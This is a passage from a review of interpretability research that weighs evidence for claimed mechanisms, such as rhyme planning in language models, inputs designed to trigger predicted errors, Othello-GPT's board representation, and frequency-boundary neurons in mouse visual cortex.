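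Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) answer the objection most directly in *What's the plan?*, with a test that needs no steering. They let models write second lines normally, then removed the first line and the last word of the second. For example, a model had to finish "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the line before it. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme with "brick", the remaining text should still lead to a word like "trick". In all 23 models tested, the word the model supplied came from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

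Subject matter could explain some of this. A first line ending in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely, so "light" is a likely ending even without a plan. Maar and colleagues partly address this by steering models towards a different rhyme while keeping the first lines the same. The resulting lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to the original one. However, they calculated each steering direction by averaging over lines with the same rhyme, so the direction could also encode some subject matter that those lines share.

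### Which open models plan

Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the original result because Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private. The method has been easier to share, however. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations jointly replicated and extended work with attribution graphs. Planning studies on open models have used both these graphs and methods that need less compute.

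Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) were the first to try the carrot couplet on an open model, and they found no planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, they gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and something in between. No feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which matches the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to see.

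The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to calculate the n-th tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. A feature promoting "2" was active before the model began the formula, and suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect solution. But the researchers trace this plan to the network's first layer at the word "find" in the task description, where the model has combined very little context, so this seems to be weak evidence of a plan for the formula.

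Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in the "a" or "an" task increased with model size. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did worse, but boosting their planning features improved their answers considerably, so they had part of the mechanism.

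The same models did little planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the larger models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards a new rhyme, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to it about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. Their wording earlier in the line changed too, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly early and helped set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

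Ma and Rui looked for the newline mechanism in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the newline than from those at the first word of the second line. They then tested whether the models used this information by swapping the newline's activations between prompts.

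Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used information about the rhyme at the newline. Swapping activations there between two prompts produced the other prompt's rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. The 95% confidence interval was wide (48–78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. Swapping at the rhyme word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as swapping at the newline began to work. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the newline. In the other 13 models, a probe could often read the rhyme at the newline, but swapping activations there had little or no effect, so a probe alone would have suggested planning where the models were not using the information.

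Maar and colleagues had already found a similar result with a different intervention. Steering at the newline had a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, a model Ma and Rui did not test. The agreement between the two studies on Gemma-3-27B is good evidence that the mechanism is real and not specific to Claude.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Candidate words at the newline in about half of poems |
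| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Carrot couplet, 60 coding tasks | None in the couplet, 13 coding tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion parameters | Articles, couplets | Articles, most reliably at 14 billion; little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Couplets, questions | Some in every model; strong newline effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
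| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion parameters | Couplets | Newline effect only in Gemma-3-27B |

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues conclude that it is not universal. Much of the disagreement comes from their different criteria for planning.

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in every model by intervening at the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence of planning by itself, because that word sets the rhyme. A model that improvised the second line and looked back at that word only at the end would also change its rhyme if someone altered the word. Their stronger evidence is that normally written lines lead towards the right rhyme, but the last few words of a line can produce this effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that carry the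 rhyme information mostly affect word choice towards the end of the line. Planning a short phrase near the end of the line would also fit Hanna and Ameisen's results.

Hanna and Ameisen's test of the wording was also less sensitive. They kept the first line in the context and continued steering the model while it generated the final word. Both gave the model strong information about which rhyme to use, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made any contribution from the wording easier to detect.

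Their question-answering test also measured something different from Hanna and Ameisen's. When they steered the models at the question mark towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", all 23 used "a" more often and "an" less often. But a small model can shift slightly in the right direction and still usually choose the wrong article.

Larger models generally show more planning, but size doesn't determine whether they use the newline, since Gemma-2-9B does and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Instruction tuning seems to help with planning. Maar and colleagues measured higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models, and Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B without this tuning solved all 11 improvised coding tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often still planned, but towards the wrong word.

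### The couplet result and the five questions

The team says it fixed its labels before running the intervention tests, but no public record of its predictions predates those tests. The timing is clearer for the later studies, because Lindsey and colleagues published their account of the newline in March 2025, before anyone tested it in these open models. They presented their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without guaranteeing that the mechanisms would occur elsewhere, so the many models without a newline effect do not refute their findings.

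The result of the position test and the changes in the middle of the line follow from planning and would be surprising if the model improvised. Several explanations could account for a change in the final word alone or for the effect of steering at the rhyme word.

The same team proposed the explanation and tested it, on a model whose internals only their company could access. The later work is more independent, but two of the studies share an author with the original paper. Emmanuel Ameisen worked on the Qwen3 study, and Callum McDougall on the 23-model study. The studies by Nainani and colleagues and by Ma and Rui share no authors with the original paper.

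Lindsey and colleagues used new poems but the same model. The open-model studies used new models and prompts, and often new methods. They support planning in general much more widely than they support the newline mechanism.

All the important tests could have failed, and several did on open models. Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same couplet that made the result famous. The original claim was harder to refute, because a team that finds planned words in half of its poems can attribute the other half to gaps in its transcoder. The team could not do this if it had predicted, before computing the graphs, which poems would show a plan.

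## Inputs built to make a model fail in a predicted way

Lindsey and colleagues tested for planning by changing activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a harder test, researchers use their explanation of a model to design an untried input, predict the mistake it will cause, and run the unmodified model on it.

For the prediction to succeed, the component has to respond to the new input as expected, and the rest of the network has to pass the effect on instead of compensating for it. Steering can skip the first condition by forcing activations to values that no real input would produce. A prediction that names the specific mistake is also less likely to succeed by luck. An image classifier with 1,000 categories can get a picture wrong in 999 ways, so a strange picture that merely confuses it will seldom cause the mistake chosen in advance.

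Odd inputs can make a model fail for many reasons, so a good experiment also includes equally odd inputs that should not cause the predicted mistake, and reports how many inputs the researchers tried. Most adversarial examples, which some researchers attribute to overlapping features, don't test an explanation, because an algorithm finds them by searching for any change that alters the answer.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use what they learn about a model's internals to design difficult tests that expose failures standard evaluations miss. In one of its examples, a machine translation model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both accounts can pass a reproducibility check, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

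### A baseball on a whale

An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of an image network represents. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made atlases for InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and generated a picture to represent the average activations in each cell. They also estimated which categories the activations in each cell supported.

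Among the cells compared for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one on the shark side seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to classify it as "great white shark". A small baseball did change the classification to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball".

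The team then tried ten patches for each pair of categories they had examined, each on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended category in about two in five images, or about one in two when the team used the most effective size and the best corner of each image. They also compared the patches with random noise, to check whether the baseball worked only by covering part of the whale. Other recognisable objects, such as an apple, would have been a stricter comparison.

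Carter and colleagues say that they found no usable patch for some pairs of categories and that some pictures in the atlas had no effect, but they don't report how many. Patches designed by an optimisation algorithm are far more reliable, but the algorithm needs no explanation of the network, whereas here people chose both the baseball and the intended mistake by looking at a map of the network's features.

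### Neurons described by formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas. For example, one neuron in a network that recognises scenes responded to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search built formulas of up to ten terms and scored each one by its overlap with the neuron's activity:

overlap = area where both the formula and the neuron are active / area where either is active

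The average overlap rose from 0.059 for single terms to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms, so even the long formulas were far from complete descriptions.

They then looked for neurons that linked a category to an unreliable cue. One neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The neuron for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto", although the formula implied only that "swimming hole" would become less likely.

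Mu and Andreas did the same with a network that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the network more likely to output "contradiction". Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the right answer became "neither", but the network output "contradiction".

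Mu and Andreas picked these examples by hand, and they give neither an overall success rate nor the number of attempts. Some of the mistakes also occurred in up to three other image networks whose neurons they had not examined. This makes the result more general but weaker evidence for the neuron descriptions, because, as Mu and Andreas point out, a mistake shared by several networks probably comes from a bias in the pictures they all trained on. The "nobody" mistake has a similar problem, since other researchers had already found that the word was strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. The igloo mistake did not occur in the other networks, so it is better evidence for the description of that neuron.

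### Written words that override the picture

OpenAI trained its CLIP model to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. According to OpenAI, one neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the team used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known of these "typographic attacks", CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod.

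According to the article's notes on who did what, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that it was using text to classify images, Radford suggested typographic attacks, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked. The prediction therefore came before the test, but predicting the apple result required only knowing that CLIP reads labels. The dollar signs depend more on the neuron, because they don't spell out the name of the category.

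### Repeating both names

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research described the circuit GPT-2 uses to predict "Mary" after "John gave the book to" in a sentence that has already mentioned Mary and John. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to stop the final heads from attending to "John", so the final heads copy "Mary" instead.

If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence about the person who should receive the object, such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the other name. The second version is a better control than random noise because it differs from the first only in which name it repeats.

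The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Some heads also attended to the second "Mary" in a way the original analysis had not covered. GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher probability in most of the sentences, so its answer cannot depend on repetition alone.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Old emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line length, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict line breaks. The model receives tokens with no indication of their length in characters or of where the margin is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

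The main example limits lines to 50 characters, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

The team began with an attribution graph, then worked out the main steps:

1. **Counting the current line.** Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last newline. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens.
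2. **Finding the limit.** At each newline, the model represents the length of the line that has just ended.
3. **Comparing the two.** "Boundary heads" attend strongly to the previous newline when the current count is slightly below the line length.
4. **Deciding.** Later features combine the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word. They promote a newline if the word is too long.

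The model represents the character count as a position on a curve. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and two are usually active at once. When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line length, because a boundary head can rotate the curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger line length.

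After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others. A single head's output varies almost entirely along one line, and the first head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The other heads have different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes cases that a single head cannot. The prediction is modest, but it is useful because it concerns components that the team had not yet identified.

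To test whether the count affects the output, the team replaced it with the average for another count c:

new activations = old activations − average for the true count + average for c

Making this change in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### The "@@" illusion

The team next looked for an input that would disrupt the counting without editing the activations directly. In other kinds of text, they found that counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and there it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than a newline. The string has no such meaning in ordinary prose, so inserting it there might disrupt the count.

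Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line made the heads attend to "@@" as well as to the previous newline. This disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

For comparison, the researchers tried 180 different two-character strings in the same positions. In the original passage, the model gave a newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this only moderately, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few strings had a much larger effect, and most of these looked like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". The strings that most disrupted the heads' attention also tended to change the newline's probability the most.

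The illusion also worked when the team asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two texts. The model tended to judge the text containing "@@" only by the part after it. If that part was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as shorter. This result fits the explanation particularly well because it suggests that the model starts measuring at "@@".

The team had already chosen "@@" from the attention patterns, rather than picking it afterward as the most damaging of 180 strings. But they had also seen the heads attend to it in diffs, so the new finding was that the heads did the same in prose and that this changed the output.

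A rival explanation is that strings like "@@" and "}}" make the passage look like code, where the model may predict line breaks differently. The link with the heads' attention favours the counting explanation but doesn't prove it, since code-like strings could affect both the attention and the newline prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if stopping the heads from attending to "@@" brought the newline back. Researchers could also make the prediction more exact by moving "@@" along the line and calculating in advance where the model should break it.

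Other researchers have started to study counting in open models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's work in models such as Llama 3.1 8B but reports a difference. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles newlines.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

A few well-chosen inputs can test an explanation, but a model's users would rather know which of thousands of unfamiliar inputs it will get wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these errors from known mechanisms, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They reasoned that if a mechanism produces the right answers on familiar inputs, the model is more likely to answer an unfamiliar input correctly when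 it uses the same mechanism.

In sentences about Mary and John, for example, the mechanism has to work out whether the answer is the first or second name. Huang and colleagues first found the directions in the activations that carry this information. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and save its activations in those directions.
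2. Paste them into several sentences that the model has already completed correctly.
3. Check how often the model now gives the name in the position that the new sentence indicates.

A high score means the new sentence has produced an intermediate result that the model can reliably use elsewhere. The team evaluated the scores by calculating the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

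The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on activations at the last token of the prompt. In the price task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits. The confidence figures are for the best version the team tested.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
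| Names, from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prices, but it was little better than guessing after the currency changed. Across five tasks with two kinds of unfamiliar input each, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases.

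The method works best when researchers understand the task. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, the team knew only how the model handled the format, and on familiar questions the method did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. Some early features strongly affected the answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

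Counterfactual simulation also predicts less than the baseball experiment did. It needs the model's activations on the unfamiliar input, so it can flag a likely mistake only once the model has processed that input. It also doesn't predict which mistake the model will make.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions without using activations from unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j in a string of length n. The training data fitted two rules:

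- **Counting:** o(n) = c(n), so the totals are equal.
- **Nesting:** the totals are equal, and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position, so no bracket closes before it opens.

Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())", or met neither condition, like "()))". A network could therefore classify them all correctly by checking either condition. Only the test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers without being properly nested.

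All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and another 18 went by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This last shortcut would have failed on the familiar strings.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked nesting violations, which are positions where the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones. They predicted that networks with heads that did this on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those flagged by this method mostly followed the rule. The method flagged 68% of all the networks that mostly followed it.

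On networks held back from the fitting, predictions based on the heads had an AUC of 0.85, and predictions based only on depth, width and weight decay had an AUC of 0.95. But when the team tested combinations of depth and weight decay that were missing from the fitting data, the heads scored 0.73 and the training settings scored 0.54, so the heads contained information that the settings did not. A classifier using five simple attention statistics, with no reference to nesting, scored 0.88 and 0.75 on the same two tests, so the interpretation made the prediction easier to understand but not more accurate.

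The team also studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules gave the same answers on the training sentences. Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary were again more likely to follow the grammatical rule, with 76% precision and 85% recall.

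### Why a correct forecast may not support the mechanism

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks needed these heads. In the bracket networks, they replaced every head's attention pattern with equal attention to all earlier tokens. The effect depended on which of two types of head a network had:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always favour positions that violate nesting. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation, as one would expect.
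- **Sign-matching heads** favour such positions only if the string also ends in violation. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *better* after the ablation.

Sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well. In the question models, ablating the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

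The prediction came true, but the obvious explanation, that the networks follow the nesting rule because these heads check for nesting, was wrong for the sign-matching heads and got no support from the question models. This is a problem for anyone who treats a successful prediction as evidence for a causal mechanism. A barometer can forecast a storm without causing it, because both depend on the air pressure. The team suggests that training that produces the nesting rule may similarly produce sign-matching heads as a by-product, or that the heads may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

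However, the result depends partly on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues made their predictions from the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, but the contrast between the two types appeared when they classified heads by behaviour on new strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the new strings. When heads were classified by behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less well. The question models may also have had other heads that compensated for the ablated ones, as Singh and colleagues found with induction heads. Li and colleagues call a negative ablation result weak evidence against a mechanism.

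This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features predict best. They predicted individual answers from one model, where an error in an intermediate step often leads to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks had learned, and anything correlated with the rule across training runs can help. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even when the true mechanism is unknown.

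### The predicted failures and the five questions

| Question | Baseball and other patches | Both names repeated | "@@" in prose | Nesting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the result? | Yes, by the team's account | Apparently, but without a dated record | Yes, by the team's account | Partly, through tests on held-out networks |
| Follows from the mechanism? | Yes, including the particular mistake | Yes, though it is also easy to guess | Yes, but looking like code is a possible rival | No, simpler statistics did as well |
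| Who ran the test? | The same team | The same team | The same team | The same team |
| New models or data? | Altered images, same network | New sentences, same model | Altered text, same model | Held-out networks, then another task |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, and it did on about three in five images | Yes, and most sentences caused no error | Yes | Yes, and it missed about a third of the nesting networks |

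None of these studies includes a public, dated record of its predictions. The held-out networks in Li and colleagues' study give some protection against overfitting, but the team had studied the whole population before deciding which heads to look for.

Huang and colleagues' work is more independent in one respect, because they took their account of the names task from Kevin Wang's team, which had studied GPT-2, and applied it to a much newer model. The "@@" test links a particular component to a particular failure most closely, and its 180 comparison strings make the result much harder to attribute to luck. It is also one of the easiest to repeat, since anyone with an open model that counts characters can insert the same strings.

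## Predictions tested by other people in other systems

In most of the cases so far, the people who proposed an explanation were also the first to test it, usually on the same kind of network. Other people's work has also tested ideas from interpretability in a network that plays Othello, in the visual cortex of mice, and in language models that don't use attention. When one group proposes an idea and another tests it, they have less opportunity to adjust the idea or the test so that the two agree, but it can be unclear whether the idea led anyone to the result.

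### An Othello network that seemed to break the rule

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them all, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on random legal Othello games written as lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the board position. To test whether it computed the position anyway, the team trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty.

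They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe measures how far the activations point in certain directions, while a non-linear probe is a small network that can combine those measurements in more complicated ways. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that the non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. The linear probes did much worse, at 20.4%.

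This was evidence against the assumption that networks represent features as directions, because a linear probe should have found a direction for "F5 is black" if Othello-GPT had one. Li's team also adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe gave a different board position, and the network then chose moves that were legal in the new position. The network therefore seemed to use what the non-linear probe had found.

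### Mine and theirs

Neel Nanda suspected that the network stored something simpler as directions, and that the non-linear probe was calculating the colours from it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), he explains that he put the probes aside and looked for neurons that mattered when he changed the last move of a game. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when white was, so it seemed to detect whose discs they were rather than their colour.

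This would explain why the linear probes failed. Let s be 1 if a square holds a black disc and −1 if it holds a white one, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Suppose the network stores

m = s × t

which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". To recover the colour, a probe has to calculate m × t. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, and m alone is no guide to the colour when each player has the move half the time. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication. But if a researcher trains a linear probe only on black's turns, t is always 1, m equals s, and the probe should work.

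Nanda tried this, and the probe was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped the labels. A separate probe trained on white's turns pointed in nearly the opposite direction, as the formula implies. When he reversed the reading for a single square, the network often chose its move as if the disc had changed owner. He called these edits the weakest part of the work, because he tried only a few positions and sometimes had to adjust their strength or the layer.

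Later measurements support the main result. Nanda's probes had skipped the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison on the network that Li's team released, and reports that a linear probe is 74.5% accurate when pieces are labelled black and white, but 98.6% accurate when they are labelled mine and theirs. A non-linear probe does no better with the mine and theirs labels, so its extra power isn't needed. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg also report in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that they could control the network accurately by adding and subtracting directions.

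### Who expected a linear code

Before he trained the new probe, Nanda wrote in his research notes, which he quotes in the post, that linear probes might fail "because it's turn based". So he had predicted the new probe's success, though he published the note only with the result. The "mine" and "theirs" labels don't count as a prediction, because he got them from a neuron in the same network.

The broader expectation that some linear code existed came earlier. Nanda says he started with this assumption, although the experiments by Li's team made him doubt it. He also reports that Chris Olah had "pre-registered" the same expectation in a private discussion with Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper and thought the code was truly non-linear. Nanda heard about this only afterwards, and there is no public record. Even so, a disagreement between two well-informed people is good evidence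 that the outcome wasn't obvious.

The broad expectation is also hard to refute, because if "mine" and "theirs" had failed, its supporters could have kept trying other labels. An afternoon's work could have refuted the narrower prediction about the new probe. By Lakatos's standard the broad expectation still did well, because it led to a fact about the network that its builders had missed.

### How the network works out the board

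A transformer has only a fixed number of layers, so it must work out the position after every move in parallel rather than updating the board move by move. Nanda found that Othello-GPT has mostly worked out the board by its fourth layer, and that later layers use the result to choose a move. Empty squares should be easy to detect, because a square outside the centre is empty unless someone has played there. The follow-up paper explains how the network detects them and identifies directions that represent the discs a move has just flipped. It also reports hints that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves near the end of a game.

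*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examines how small such a network can be. Even a transformer with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deeper network, but the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its moves. Similarly, many language models did not use the rhymes that probes could read at a line break. A four-layer network with one head per layer did use the board information to choose its moves.

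Results from other networks give the finding some support. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the work to larger language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and presents its results as more direct evidence that models trained on moves learn the board. Nanda mentions a similar "my colour" pattern in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go, but he is cautious about applying the finding to language models. In Othello, the position completely determines which moves are legal, so it is worth using up to a quarter of the network's 512 dimensions to store it, whereas a model trained on language can often use shortcuts that take up less capacity.

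### Detectors for fine and coarse patterns

Spatial frequency describes how fine a visual pattern is. Fur and printed text have a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus background has a low one. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Ludwig Schubert and colleagues describe 15 neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Each neuron responds best when the boundary between the two patterns is at a particular angle, and together the neurons cover the full 360 degrees.

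The team had not expected such a feature, but its construction is simple. Some earlier neurons respond to fine textures and others to coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture neurons on one side and the coarse-texture neurons on the other, and negative weights for the opposite arrangement. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. The team found similar neurons in three other image networks, always about 29–33% of the way through the layers. They suggested that "perhaps" natural vision uses frequency this way too.

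Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described neurons in mice that resemble these detectors. They used a method called an inception loop:

1. **Record.** They showed 5,100 photographs to an awake mouse while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision.
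2. **Model.** Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. For 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and real responses to new photographs was 0.71, after a correction for noise.
3. **Generate.** For each neuron they studied, they used the model to create the image that should excite it most. They then created 20 more images that differed as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that response.
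4. **Test.** The next day, they showed the new images to the same neurons.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the predicted 85%. The images for many neurons had the same two-part structure. One part of the neuron's field of view needed a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any patch of a particular texture. Images built with this structure produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images that used a shifting texture everywhere produced only 31%.

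The two parts also differed in frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about three quarters had finer detail in the texture part. The team then took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with stripes. Almost every neuron responded most to an image with a boundary, and for more than three quarters, the stripes on the two sides differed in frequency. Simulated versions of the two classic types of cortical cell mostly responded best to uniform stripes, so the method doesn't produce a preference for boundaries by itself.

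However, the team ran the stripe experiment only on the predictive model, not on the mice. The recordings from live mice support the two-part structure more directly than they support the preference for frequency boundaries.

### Whether the network guided the search in mice

Ding and colleagues appear to have noticed the match afterwards. Their method looks for any change in an image that a neuron tolerates, and nothing in it is specific to frequency. The abstract of their first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), already reports boundaries defined by frequency but doesn't mention artificial networks. The abstract of the 2025 version draws the comparison with artificial networks. The published abstract leaves it out, but the paper's discussion makes the connection to high-low frequency detectors.

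Schubert's team published their suggestion two years before the first preprint, so the timing fits a novel prediction. But they qualified it with "perhaps", so a mouse without such neurons would not have counted against their account of InceptionV1. The match is also loose, because Schubert's team define their detectors by frequency alone, whereas Ding and colleagues define the mouse neurons by which part tolerates a shifting texture, with frequency as a further tendency.

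The neuroscientists weren't looking for the pattern, so the resemblance is better evidence of a shared solution than if they had set out to confirm it. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's authors, says that differences in texture and frequency are just what is needed to separate an object from its background. Any visual system that handles natural scenes might therefore develop such detectors.

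A riskier prediction could be drawn from the account of how InceptionV1 builds its detectors. If the mouse builds its detectors the same way, a two-part neuron should receive input from neurons that respond to fine textures in one part of its field and from neurons that respond to coarse textures in the other. Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a map of the connections between neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, to compare 706 connected pairs. They found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed into them. They did not test for separate fine and coarse inputs, but a larger map of this kind might make that test possible.

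### Recall tasks as a test for new architectures

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length of the text. Several teams have tried to replace it with a cheaper operation called a convolution, which mixes each token with earlier ones according to how far back they are:

yᵢ = Σ kⱼ uᵢ₋ⱼ

Here uᵢ₋ⱼ is the information at the token j places back, and kⱼ is a set of weights that is the same for every text. Architectures such as H3, Hyena and RWKV combine this kind of operation with gating, which multiplies the result by another version of the input.

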